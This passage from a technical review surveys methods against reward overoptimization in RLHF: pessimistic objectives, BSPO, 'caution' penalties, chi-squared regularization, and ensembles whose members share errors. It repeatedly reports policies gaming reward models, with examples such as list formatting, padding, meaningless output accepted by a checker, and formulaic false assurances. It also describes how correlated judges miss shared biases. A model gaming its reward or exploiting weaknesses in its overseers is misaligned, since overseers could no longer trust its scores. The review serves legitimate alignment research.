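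### How far the claim reaches

Xu and colleagues prove that their method does nearly as well as any best-of-n policy that the dataset covers. Let *N* be the number of comparisons, *C* a coefficient that grows as the comparisons cover the competing policy less well, and *R* the largest score the reward model can give, positive or negative. If the true reward is among the reward models under consideration, then with high probability the shortfall in true reward is at most a constant times

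$$\frac{(1+e^{R})^2\,(C^2+1)}{\sqrt N}$$

and a further factor for the complexity of the reward model. With R = 5, the term (1 + e^R)² is already about 22,000. The theorem describes how the shortfall shrinks with more data, but it can't certify that a particular reward model is safe.

The theorem also doesn't cover the PPO policy. It compares best-of-n policies that share a base policy and a value of *n*, and best-of-64 can't move more than about 3.2 nats from its base policy. The restriction to best-of-n therefore limits KL even though the objective has no KL term. Xu and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix that best-of-n implicitly relies on KL regularization. Their PPO policy, trained without a KL penalty, drifted 114 nats from the reference policy, so only the experiment supports the claim for PPO.

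The search for overrated responses has the same limited range. One pass through TL;DR's roughly 93,000 comparisons, with 64 draws each, produces about 6 million summaries. An exploit that the base policy writes once in a million attempts would appear about six times, but one that it writes once in a trillion would almost certainly never appear. PPO could still reach the rarer exploit gradually by reinforcing intermediate steps. PPO found nothing disastrous, which suggests that the corrections carried over to responses the search never produced. It is unclear how long this would last, because the results describe the end of each run and don't show whether quality was still stable.

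The evaluations also don't measure the possible harms of drift. For a 40-token summary, 114 nats is nearly 3 nats per token, so the typical token is about 17 times as likely under the optimized policy as under the reference policy. A policy that has changed this much may have lost other abilities, which neither task tests. The IMDB score measures only sentiment, so a review that is just a string of compliments could score very well. On TL;DR, the results were judged by Qwen rather than by people, and Qwen may share some of the reward model's biases.

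PET looks like a workable substitute for the KL penalty for a developer with a narrow task and a 1-billion-parameter model, but it doesn't produce more reward for the same drift in these PPO runs.

### Pessimistic methods that keep a KL term

RPO comes from Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*. They begin with nearly the same contest as PET but give the policy a KL penalty. With ω as the weight on the policy's score and the annotators' preferred responses y_w as the baseline, the problem is

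$$\max_\pi \min_r\; \Big\{ \omega\,\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y) - r(x,y_w)\big] - \omega\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) + L(r) \Big\}$$

Under some conditions on the set of reward models, the order of max and min doesn't matter. For any fixed *r*, the best policy then has the familiar exponential form and contributes ωβ log Z(x). Writing *r* in terms of that policy, as DPO does, cancels log Z(x) and leaves, apart from a constant,

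$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) + \omega\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi(y_w|x)\big]$$

The max-min problem between the policy and the reward model reduces to DPO plus supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses. This reduction requires the KL term, which gives a formula for the best policy under a given reward.

Liu and colleagues illustrate the benefit of the imitation loss with three possible responses, *a*, *b* and *c*, worth 1, 0.5 and 0. The data consist of one comparison, in which *a* beat *b*. DPO can minimize its loss by never giving *b*, even if it gives *c* half the time. The imitation loss moves all the probability to *a*. They note that changing β in DPO rescales each example's contribution to an update, while the imitation loss changes the update's direction.

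Their theorem has almost the same form as PET's, with an extra term equal to the competing policy's drift divided by √N. Xu and colleagues cite this term as a drawback of the KL penalty. With 93,000 comparisons, though, it adds only 0.01 to the bound for a competing policy 3 nats away and 0.33 for one 100 nats away. Both amounts are small compared with a factor that can run into the thousands, so removing the term is a minor improvement.

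In practice, RPO's gains were modest. Liu and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter chat models, and GPT-4 preferred RPO to DPO 56% of the time for one and 54% for the other. Each comparison used 150 prompts, so margins this small could easily be due to chance. RPO also scored higher on two standard chat benchmarks, by anywhere from a negligible amount to about 2 percentage points on the length-adjusted measure. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, RPO did worse than DPO on both tasks.

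The method in *Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism* (Gupta, Fisch and colleagues, 2025) is more similar to PET, but it keeps updating the adversary while the policy trains. It alternates between updating the policy to win comparisons and updating the adversary, which judges those comparisons, to make the policy lose. A penalty keeps the judge's predictions on the preference data close to its original ones. The judge is a reward model in one version, PRPO, and a preference model in the other, P3O. A preference model reads two responses together and predicts which one people would choose. If the policy finds a new exploit at 50 nats, later updates to the judge can correct for it, whereas PET's reward model is already frozen.

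Pessimism about pairwise preferences needs an extra precaution. Suppose response 1 always beats response 2, and nobody has compared response 3 with anything. Response 3 might beat response 1, so the best strategy against the worst possible opponent is to give response 3 half the time. A pessimistic reward model would instead give response 3 a low score. Gupta and colleagues fix this by restricting the opponent to responses that the data cover. They prove that the resulting policy wins at least close to half of its comparisons against any policy that the data cover. In their language model experiments, they set the weight of the added restriction to zero because the reference policy already resembled the data.

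Both methods keep the KL penalty, but with β = 0.00001. A KL divergence of 100 nats therefore adds a penalty of only 0.001, which is small compared with the policy's win rate, which ranges from 0 to 1. These experiments come much closer to supporting Xu and colleagues' claim than RPO does.

On TL;DR, Gupta and colleagues trained a 770-million-parameter policy for 20,000 steps with a 3-billion-parameter judge. The main baseline was REINFORCE, a simpler relative of PPO, with its KL coefficient tuned over seven values. In comparisons judged by a separate model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, PRPO's summaries beat REINFORCE's 58% of the time, and P3O's did so 63% of the time. Performance didn't decline with longer training. With 8-billion-parameter models on Anthropic's helpfulness data, the win rates against REINFORCE were closer to even, at 46% for PRPO and 54% for P3O.

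On the helpfulness task, REINFORCE formatted nearly every answer as a list, the same exploit that Eisenstein and colleagues' ensembles failed to stop. PRPO and P3O stayed much closer to the share of lists in the data. Answers from REINFORCE were also 40 to 50% longer. This fits the simplified case above, since lists were about equally common among preferred and rejected responses, so a judge can remove a bonus for lists without predicting the comparisons any worse.

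The summarization win rates deserve some suspicion because Gupta and colleagues told Gemini to prefer "very short" summaries, and the pessimistic policies wrote the shortest ones. When a Reddit user asked about pain while running a year after having a baby, both pessimistic summaries left out the baby, a detail a doctor would probably want. The helpfulness results also depended heavily on the instructions. PRPO's win rate against REINFORCE rose from 46% to 59% when Gupta and colleagues asked for answers that were helpful but not too wordy. The paper also contradicts itself on drift. REINFORCE drifts less than the pessimistic methods on summaries according to the text, but more according to a figure caption, so the comparison can't show which method earns more reward per nat.

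Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, report that a stricter KL penalty early in training can make later reward hacking worse. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen policy with DPO at three KL penalty strengths (β = 0.31, 1.0 and 2.38), then continued with reinforcement learning on grade-school math problems, using the average score of three reward models. Their measure of hacking damage rose with β, from 31 to 43 to 146, but three results would fall in this order by chance one time in six. The KL penalty in the later stage also increased with β, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The damage measure counts only periods when the normalized proxy reward exceeded normalized accuracy. However, the proxy reward was mostly below accuracy on this scale, by as much as 3 million in the run with the lowest β, probably because the normalization divided by a starting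 value near zero. They suggest that a high β causes the damage by making the policy's answers less varied, but the proof in the appendix implies the opposite, and the measured variety barely differed. The experiment also doesn't test pessimistic rewards, because it used a plain average with no uncertainty penalty.

### Dropping the penalty when a rule checks the answer

Many recent recipes for training reasoning models have no KL penalty, which might suggest that it is unnecessary. *DAPO* omits it because a model learning to write long chains of reasoning is supposed to move far from where it started. *UloRL* (2025), a recipe for very long outputs, follows DAPO in omitting the penalty, and *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) also uses DAPO's objective.

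Unlike RLHF, these systems take their reward from a rule instead of a learned model. DAPO gives a response +1 if its final answer is equivalent to the correct one and −1 otherwise. Such a rule is as accurate at a KL divergence of 200 nats from the initial policy as at 2, because it wasn't trained on a limited range of responses. The policy can still reach a right answer through bad reasoning, but it can't get more reward by producing text that the rule scores unreliably. DAPO uses the rule because reward models are prone to reward hacking, so its success without a KL penalty is no evidence that a learned reward would be safe without one.

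Ackermann and colleagues' math policy learned to exploit a judge model. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) describes a similar failure in which the policy exploited a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to check answers. The policy learned to produce meaningless output that the checker accepted, and training eventually collapsed.

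## Penalizing responses unlike the ones the reward model knows

Reward models are least reliable on responses unlike those in their training data. Ensemble disagreement is a poor way to detect such responses, because the members can extrapolate in the same direction. Some methods therefore measure unfamiliarity directly. One checks whether each token could plausibly have come from the comparison data, and another checks whether a second network can predict the reward model's internal features. Chi-squared regularization instead limits how much more likely any response can be under the policy than under the reference policy.

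### Tokens that the comparisons don't support

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* proposes BSPO, a method whose reward model both scores responses and estimates how likely each next token is in text like the comparison data. The reward model keeps the language model's layer for predicting the next token and adds a layer that outputs a score. Training combines the usual Bradley-Terry loss with next-token prediction on the responses in the comparisons.

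BSPO treats a token as unsupported if that probability is no more than 1 in 10,000. A single unsupported token makes the whole response unsupported.

To check whether this identifies unreliable scores, the researchers collected responses from PPO training and paired each with the initial policy's answer to the same prompt. In one run, the proxy reward model agreed with the gold model about which answer was better 75.9% of the time when the response was supported and 58.1% when it wasn't. The rates were 72% and 62% in a second run, and 75% and 59% in a third. Unsupported responses became more common as training went on, so some of the gap may come from comparing heavily optimized responses with lightly optimized ones. Comparing responses from the same training step would separate the two effects.

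BSPO changes the training target of PPO's value model, which estimates the reward that a partly written response will eventually earn. The target stays the same after a supported token but is fixed at −15 after an unsupported one, a value chosen to be lower than any reward the response could earn. PPO then makes unsupported tokens less likely because they appear to lead to very low rewards.

A KL penalty or a variance penalty changes the reward of nearly every response, whereas BSPO leaves the values of supported tokens the same as in ordinary training once the policy uses only those tokens. The paper proves that, with exact updates, the policy keeps improving until it has the highest proxy reward of all policies that use only supported tokens. The theorem offers no protection against errors the reward model makes on supported responses.

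Floor values from −10 to −25 gave similar results. The threshold mattered more. Thresholds from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁶ worked well, but the policy improved more slowly at 10⁻³, probably because it rules out acceptable tokens, and at 10⁻⁷, probably because it lets bad ones through.

### The same test for a KL penalty and two ensembles

The study compared BSPO with plain PPO, PPO with a KL penalty, and ensembles of four reward models using the worst-case and variance-penalized rules. It also included constrained PPO, which tries to hold the proxy reward at a level found in earlier experiments. An 8-billion-parameter gold model labeled 30,000 comparisons, and the proxies had 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters. The policy was Alpaca-7B, an instruction-following version of Llama.

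BSPO finished with the highest gold reward at all three proxy sizes, and that reward was still rising. Most of the other methods, including the ensembles, overoptimized. The paper plots these results but doesn't give final values, so it's hard to say how large the lead was. Adding 15% label noise lowered every method's gold reward but left BSPO ahead.

The researchers also plotted gold reward against KL divergence for BSPO and for runs with several KL coefficients. BSPO's gold reward kept rising at larger KL divergences than the KL-penalized runs could reach without overoptimizing. They explain that a KL penalty confines the policy to a region around its starting point, which differs in shape from the region where the reward model is accurate.

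This is good evidence that BSPO can benefit from drifting further, but weaker evidence that it earns more gold reward at the same drift. The plot doesn't include the ensembles. The published algorithm contains an optional KL term, and the list of settings gives no coefficient for it, so a KL penalty may have contributed to BSPO's results.

A second experiment replaced the synthetic labels with UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and used GPT-4o as the judge. The table shows how often each policy beat the initial one.

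| Method | After 79 steps | After 158 steps |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 50.8% | 46.8% |
| Worst-case ensemble | 53.2% | 51.8% |
| BSPO | 57.5% | 61.5% |

The worst-case rule prevented most of PPO's decline but produced little improvement. BSPO improved throughout, and its final policy beat the final worst-case policy 57% of the time. This experiment had no KL-penalized run, so the comparison with a KL penalty comes only from the synthetic experiment.

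Although BSPO doesn't target length, its answers stayed moderately long, while those from plain PPO and the variance-penalized ensemble grew almost to the 512-token limit. This result is encouraging but doesn't explain why BSPO avoided this growth, since a long answer can consist entirely of supported tokens.

### Predicting the reward model's features

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, adapt a technique for exploration called random network distillation. In the original, a predictor network learns to reproduce the output of a fixed, randomly initialized network in situations that an agent has already visited. Its predictions are poor in new situations, so the agent receives a bonus wherever the error is large and learns to explore. Caution subtracts the error instead:

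$$\tilde r(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\,\big\|P(x,y) - T(x,y)\big\|^2$$

Here T(x, y) is the set of features that the reward model computes in its first ten layers, and P(x, y) is the predictor's guess at them. Yu and colleagues trained the predictor on up to 5,000 responses that the policy wrote to training questions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. This training needs no human labels, and "familiar" therefore refers to the policy's own ordinary answers, which stand in for the reward model's training data.

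They tested caution with best-of-*n* sampling from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, using a reward model from the OpenAssistant project. They used GSM8K and, without retraining the predictor, the harder MATH-500 and BigBench-Hard, a collection of difficult, mostly non-mathematical reasoning tasks. Each table cell gives the highest accuracy at any *n*, then the accuracy at *n* = 512.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
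|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Reward model with caution | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |
| Caution alone | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

Any rule that picks the top-scoring response out of 512 has the same drift, about 5.2 nats by the best-of-*n* formula, so the GSM8K column is a comparison at equal drift. Caution adds 9.6 percentage points there. Caution doesn't remove overoptimization completely. In Yu and colleagues' results, accuracy with caution ends 1.5 points below its peak, although they write that it rises steadily with *n*.

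The choice of features was essential. When the predictor learned to match a random network, as in the original technique, accuracy on GSM8K at *n* = 512 never exceeded 74.9%. Although predictors with the reward model's own architecture had about half the prediction error of simpler ones, they gave lower final accuracy (78% to 80%, compared with 81% to 82%), probably because they had also learned to predict unfamiliar features.

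### When it is better to ignore the reward model

On BigBench-Hard, selecting responses by caution alone works twice as well as combining caution with the reward model. Selecting by caution alone gave a correct answer on 22.1% of the problems, so the 512 responses must have included a correct one at least that often. Selecting by reward alone gave a correct answer on only 1.7%. If the reward model's 17.3% peak came at a small *n*, as seems likely, then choosing at random would have been far better than choosing by reward, because a very high reward was a sign that the response was wrong.

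An uncertainty penalty assumes that the reward model's score is informative but noisy, and corrects it where the noise is large. It isn't designed for a score that favors worse responses, and can help there only by outweighing the score. In these experiments, λ is the weight on caution, from 0 (the reward model alone) to 1 (caution alone). The main results use 0.8, which gives caution four times the reward model's weight, but the reward model's one-fifth share still halved accuracy on BigBench-Hard. A developer without an answer key would have no obvious way to know that the right λ there was 1.

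Caution alone picks the response that the reward model's early layers represent as most ordinary. This may work partly because it filters out responses that don't follow the required format. The GSM8K prompt asks for the final number after a particular marker, and Yu and colleagues explain that many responses reach the right answer without following this format.

Out of 1,000 responses to one problem, the reward model ranked a long, wrong solution first even though it ignored the required format. Penalizing unfamiliar responses moved it down to 996th. On another problem, the penalty moved a short, correct and properly formatted solution from 976th to first. These examples suggest that some of the improvement may come from better formatting. Regrading every response with a checker that accepts any clearly stated answer would show how much comes from better reasoning.

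Yu and colleagues also prove that caution helps in a simplified setting where responses are normally distributed feature vectors. The true reward depends on only some directions, and the learned reward is correct in those but adds spurious terms in others. Without caution, best-of-*n* gets only a fixed fraction of the possible improvement, however large *n* is. If the spurious part varies as much as the true part, that fraction is 1/√2, or 71%. With caution, the shortfall stays bounded as *n* grows, so the fraction approaches 100%.

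Unlike in the experiments, best-of-*n* reward in the theoretical model keeps rising with *n*, so the model doesn't reproduce the decline that caution is supposed to prevent. The proof also assumes that the predictor is trained only on responses without spurious features, whereas the experiments trained it on ordinary samples from the policy. These results also don't show how caution would perform in PPO, where the policy could learn exploits that the predictor predicts well.

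### Why chi-squared charges more for rare responses

BSPO and caution judge individual tokens or responses. Chi-squared regularization restrains the whole policy, as a KL penalty does, but measures distance differently:

$$D_{\chi^2}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \frac12\left(\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\right] - 1\right)$$

KL divergence averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, while chi-squared averages the ratio itself. If the policy makes a response 1,000 times as likely, that response contributes log 1,000, or 6.9, to the KL average and 1,000 to the chi-squared average. The table shows the effect of this difference for three changes in behavior, assuming everything else keeps its relative probability.

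| Change in the policy's answers | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Padding rises from 20% to 100% | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Lists rise from 8% to 50% | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| A one-in-a-million exploit rises to 1% | 0.08 | 50 |

Chi-squared treats common faults much as KL does, and charges hundreds of times more for the rare exploit.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that this is the right charge because chi-squared divergence measures how well the reward model's accuracy carries over to the new policy. Suppose its root-mean-square error on the reference policy's responses is ε. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average size of its error on the new policy's responses is at most

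$$\varepsilon\sqrt{C}, \qquad C = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\right] = 1 + 2\,D_{\chi^2}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

KL divergence gives no such limit. Suppose the reward model is perfect except on the one-in-a-million exploit, which it overrates by 100 points. Its root-mean-square error ε is then only 0.1. A policy that uses the exploit in 1% of its answers has a KL divergence of 0.08 nats from the reference policy, yet its average reward is too high by one point, or ten times ε. The chi-squared bound for this policy is also ten times ε, so it is almost exact here.

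The optimal policies differ accordingly. Under a KL penalty, a response's probability grows exponentially with its reward. Under a chi-squared penalty with weight β_χ, it grows in a straight line:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} = \max\left\{0,\; 1 + \frac{r(x,y) - c(x)}{\beta_\chi}\right\}$$

where c(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. In the earlier example of one-in-a-million nonsense with a proxy reward of 2, a KL coefficient of 0.1 multiplied the odds of the nonsense by about 485 million. A chi-squared coefficient of 0.1 multiplies its probability by only 21.

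Huang and colleagues derived χPO, one of the methods that Xu and colleagues compared with PET, by changing one line of DPO. χPO replaces the logarithm of the probability ratio with the ratio plus its logarithm, which corresponds to a combined chi-squared and KL penalty. The KL penalty is included because a chi-squared penalty alone can set some probabilities to exactly zero, and DPO's method of inferring a reward from a policy doesn't work at zero.

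### What chi-squared guarantees

With *N* comparisons, χPO's shortfall in true reward against any chosen competitor is, with high probability, at most a constant times

$$R\,e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{comp}}\,\log M}{N}}$$

Here C_comp is the value of C for the competing policy, R is the range of the reward, and M is the number of policies considered. The bound assumes a suitable coefficient and a policy class that contains the ideal solution. As in Jin and colleagues' theorem, the bound depends on coverage of the competing policy only. Bounds for methods without pessimism depend on the worst-covered policy that training could produce.

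As with PET, the exponential factor makes the bound too loose to certify a real model. The best coefficient also depends on the unknown quality of the competing policy, and Huang and colleagues say it is unclear how to find the coefficient from data.

Their main example has four possible answers. The reference policy gives a safe answer worth 0.5 half the time and a worthless answer nearly all the rest of the time. It gives each of the other two answers with probability 1/(2*N*). One of these is worth 1 and the other 0, but the comparisons may well contain neither, in which case the reward model's ranking of the two is arbitrary. The table shows the optimal policies for *N* = 1,000 when the reward model scores these two answers the wrong way round.

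| Penalty and coefficient | Safe answer | Bad answer the reward model prefers |
|---|---|---|
| KL, 0.05 | 4.3% | 95.7% |
| KL, 0.145 | 94.1% | 3.0% |
| Chi-squared, 0.05 | 99.4% | 0.6% |
| Chi-squared, 0.145 | 99.7% | 0.3% |

A KL coefficient of 0.145 is close to ideal here and does reasonably well, but a somewhat smaller one fails badly. The chi-squared results hardly change. Huang and colleagues also construct a harder case in which no KL coefficient works well.

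Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, apply the same penalty when choosing among sampled responses. Their algorithm uses rejection sampling, which randomly accepts or rejects each response so that the accepted ones follow the chi-squared solution, rather than always picking the highest-scoring response. They prove that ordinary best-of-*n* eventually gets worse as *n* grows, while their method's guarantee doesn't weaken with more samples. On GSM8K, accuracy rose and then fell under best-of-*n* but leveled off under their method, because the penalty's coefficient stopped the proxy reward from rising further.

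They also prove that for any algorithm of this kind, some combination of true reward and reward model leaves a shortfall of at least ¼ε√C_comp, which is 0.125 points when ε = 0.1 and C_comp = 25. Their method matches this bound up to a constant factor, so another method could improve on its worst case by at most that factor.

### The charge that chi-squared is too cautious

Yu and colleagues call the chi-squared method "overly conservative in practice" because, like KL, it penalizes a response for being rare under the policy, whether or not the reward model is likely to misjudge it. One of them, Adam Block, helped invent the method. They add that it avoided a decline in performance on most combinations of policy and reward model but struggled to beat best-of-*n* with a well-chosen *n*.

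Huang and colleagues anticipated this worry in 2024 and argued that chi-squared divergence tracks where the reward model remains accurate, so a developer can use a much smaller coefficient than KL would need and lose no more reward on good responses. This is true in the four-answer example, but the evidence from language models is less favorable. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, χPO roughly matched DPO on summaries and did worse on film reviews.

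The disagreement is about where reward models make their mistakes. A guarantee that depends only on ε has to allow for errors anywhere, including on responses that look normal. Caution does better only if large errors tend to occur on responses with unusual features, which was apparently the case on GSM8K. Huang and colleagues concede that mean squared error may not be the tightest way to describe a reward model's errors, and that their bounds may therefore be conservative.

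Yu and colleagues ran both methods on GSM8K and report that caution was more robust as *n* grew. Combining the two was about as stable as caution alone. But robustness isn't the property in dispute, since a method can fail either by declining at large *n* or by never improving much.

A better test would tune both coefficients on separate problems and then group the test problems by how often the policy solves them. If the chi-squared penalty is too conservative, it should lose most on problems where perhaps one response in 200 is correct, because it limits how far the probability of such rare answers can rise. If it loses as much on easy problems, the cause is something else, such as a badly chosen coefficient.

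### Familiar exploits and unusual answers

An exploit made of familiar parts passes all three checks. In Eisenstein and colleagues' helpfulness data, about 8% of responses were lists. In similar data, the token that opens a list would therefore have a probability of several percent, hundreds of times BSPO's threshold. Caution's predictor would have been trained on many lists if the policy already wrote them, and the chi-squared penalty for raising their share to half is only 1.2 units. A false statement in ordinary prose is even harder to catch because its wording is familiar.

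BSPO assumes a well-trained reward model and addresses only the errors that appear when responses leave that model's training data, as the BSPO paper acknowledges. If annotators preferred the wrong thing, the training comparisons include it, so BSPO does not penalize it.

These methods can also make the opposite error and penalize a good answer for being unusual. BSPO is especially prone to this because a single token below its threshold triggers the penalty. If one token in 1,000 in good text fell below the threshold, about a quarter of 300-token answers would contain at least one. Caution could reject a short, correct solution because the policy usually works through problems at length. Chi-squared regularization suppresses an excellent one-in-a-million answer as strongly as equally rare nonsense with the same score, so users would almost never see it.

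A penalty on unfamiliar responses matters most on hard problems, where the policy's usual answer is wrong. If 60% of the policy's responses make the same mistake and 5% are correct, the mistake is the more familiar answer, and the penalty can favor it.

The three methods also use different data to measure how familiar a response is. BSPO uses the comparisons, caution uses the policy's samples, and chi-squared uses the reference policy's probabilities. Huang and colleagues assume that the reference policy wrote the responses in the comparisons, which makes its probabilities a good guide to what the reward model was trained on. If other models wrote them, the comparisons can cover a response well even though it is rare under the reference policy, or barely cover one that is common.

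New prompts cause a further problem, which the BSPO paper leaves for later work. If a prompt is unlike any in the comparisons, all the possible responses to it may be unlike those the reward model was trained on. A penalty on unfamiliar responses then lowers all of their rewards and provides little signal for training the policy to prefer one over another.

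## When every reward model makes the same mistake

An ensemble lowers a response's reward only if its members disagree about the response, and a penalty on unfamiliar responses lowers the reward only if the response looks unusual. Neither lowers the reward of an ordinary-looking list that every reward model overrates. Adding more reward models helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes, and models from different developers make many of the same ones.

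### What a large ensemble converges to

Monteiro Paes and colleagues worked out exactly how much gold reward a policy loses by optimizing a proxy. Let δ be the proxy's error on a response, meaning its proxy reward minus its gold reward, and let π_gold be the best policy under the gold reward for a given β. Slightly rearranged, their result is

$$\text{lost gold reward} = -\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{gold}}}\!\left(r_{\text{gold}},\; \frac{e^{\delta/\beta}}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{gold}}}[e^{\delta/\beta}]}\right)$$

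The fraction is the reweighting by exp(error/β), called exponential tilting, which becomes more extreme as β falls. The loss is large when this reweighting makes bad responses more likely. If the error is independent of the gold reward, the covariance is zero and the policy loses no gold reward at that β, although it drifts further to reach the same gold reward.

Their theorem about ensembles concerns *n* reward models drawn independently from some distribution, such as the possible runs of one training procedure. Let r̄ be the average reward over that distribution. As *n* grows, the gap in gold reward between the policy optimized for the ensemble's mean score and the policy optimized for r̄ shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. If the reward models' errors average to zero, r̄ equals the gold reward, and the policy optimized for r̄ is the gold policy. Otherwise, r̄ includes the average error, and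 a larger ensemble approximates r̄ more closely without removing that error.

Separate pretraining keeps the quirks of any single pretrained model out of r̄, but not the annotators' habits.

Developers can't work out how many models are enough from the 1/√n rate alone, because the constant in front of it can be as large as exp(2M/β)/β, where *M* is the largest score in absolute value. With M = 2 and β = 0.1, that is more than 10¹⁸. Real constants may be far smaller, but Monteiro Paes and colleagues didn't measure them. They ran no ensemble experiments, reasoning that earlier work had already established the effect.

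The theorem also covers only the mean rule. With a variance penalty, the score from a very large ensemble converges to r̄ − λv, where *v* is the variance across training runs. If r̄ is already correct, the penalty makes the result worse, because it lowers scores for disagreement that averaging has already corrected for. If r̄ overrates an exploit, the penalty helps only if *v* is also large for that exploit. Under the worst-case rule, the score keeps falling as the ensemble grows, approaching the lowest score that any training run could produce rather than r̄.

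### What averaging leaves behind

In Afrin and Shihab's variance formula, averaging *n* reward models whose errors have variance σ² and pairwise correlation ρ leaves a common part, ρσ², and an individual part, (1−ρ)σ²/n. With ρ = 0.6, averaging five models leaves 68% of σ² (60% common and 8% individual), and averaging twenty still leaves 62%.

In best-of-*K* sampling, if the mean score's error has variance *v* and tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the mean score overrates the chosen response by at most √(2v log K) on average. With K = 64 and a standard deviation of σ = 1 for each model's error, the limit is 2.9 points for a single model, 2.4 for five models whose errors have correlation ρ = 0.6, and 1.3 for five models with independent errors.

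Disagreement between ensemble members measures only the part of their error that they don't share. The expected variance of their scores around the mean is (1−ρ)σ²(n−1)/n, where n is the number of models, σ² is the variance of each model's error, and ρ is the correlation between any two models' errors. This is 0.32 for five models with σ² = 1 and ρ = 0.6, and also for five models with σ² = 0.4 and ρ = 0. But the error left in the mean score has variance 0.68 in the first ensemble and 0.08 in the second.

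A bias shared by all the members is worse than a correlation, and it can exist even when the correlation is low. Suppose the individual errors have variance 1, and all five models overrate one exploit by 3 points. If the exploit makes up one in 1,000 ordinary responses, it adds about 0.009 to the variance, so ρ is also only about 0.009. The models would look nearly independent in an audit on ordinary responses. But a policy that found the exploit would still gain the full 3 points every time it used it, under the mean, worst-case and variance-penalized rules.

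Disagreement among reward models can't reveal a bias they all share, as Afrin and Shihab prove. If every model scores lists one point higher, the scores are the same whether the models overrate lists by a point or lists really are a point better. Any statistic computed from those scores is also the same, so distinguishing the two cases requires evidence from outside the ensemble.

That evidence can also mislead, because a common audit treats a stronger judge's score as the truth and subtracts it from each member's score. The judge's own errors then enter every difference and look exactly like an error that all the members share. Afrin and Shihab show that two outside measures with unrelated errors would solve this, but such pairs are hard to find. They tried two learned judges from different model families, whose scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on grade-school math but −0.21 on open-ended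 prompts, where developers most need reward models.

### Models from different developers

An obvious way to lower ρ is to build the ensemble from several companies' models. The largest studies of whether such models err independently use multiple-choice questions, which make shared mistakes easy to spot.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on one leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard and 42% on the second. If they had chosen among the wrong answers at random, they would have agreed 33% and 13% of the time.

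On the first leaderboard, having the same developer raised two models' agreement by only about 2 percentage points, while accuracy mattered much more. Kim and colleagues' regression predicts that two models from different companies, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, will agree on about 74% of their joint errors. A Google model and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.9% of theirs, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two.

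Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. Theirs takes the probabilities that two models give each answer, computes how often they would agree, and subtracts the agreement expected from two independent models of the same accuracy:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{expected agreement}}{1 - \text{expected agreement}}$$

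Researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with those from other developers in its group. Similarity rose with accuracy. It was only slightly higher on harder questions, which suggests that the rise doesn't happen simply because strong models are left with the same hard questions.

These figures don't translate directly into ρ, since a reward model gives a score rather than choosing an answer. Kim and colleagues' third test comes closer to measuring ρ. They had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, then subtracted a human rating from each score to get the model's error. The correlation between two models' errors was about 0.65. With that ρ, averaging five models would leave 72% of the variance. The true figure is probably lower, because any oddity in the human rating enters all 20 differences, the same problem Afrin and Shihab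 describe with a stronger judge.

Shared mistakes make voting less effective. *Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) found that 17 vision-language models from eight families were equivalent to only 2.5 to 3.6 independent voters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so the correct answer was outvoted on about 14% of all questions.

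Reward models show the same mixture of shared and separate errors. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models from three developers, built on Llama, Qwen and DeBERTa networks. All five scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated confidently than when it began with an admission of doubt. The oldest model favored long answers, while several newer ones penalized them. In an ensemble of these models, scores for padded answers would differ, so a pessimistic rule could act on the disagreement, but every model would still score false confidence higher than admitted doubt.

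Combining reward models from different companies is still worthwhile, because it removes errors that come from one company's data or one pretraining run. But the remaining errors may not be independent, and they may become more correlated as the models improve. The policy's model family also matters. Goel and colleagues found that judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after accounting for accuracy. A reward model closely related to the policy is therefore more likely to give high scores to the policy's errors.

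### Different evaluators, and a few known answers

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* used four evaluators from different model families (Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral), but they failed to prevent a collapse. The reward was the average log-probability they gave to "Yes" when asked whether a math answer was correct. Because the average was over logarithms, a single confident "No" lowered the reward more than it would have in a plain average of probabilities. The policy still learned to write formulaic reasoning that most of the evaluators scored highly even when the solution was wrong. With a single evaluator, such text included assurances that the answer was "the only logical conclusion" and endless repetition of the final number.

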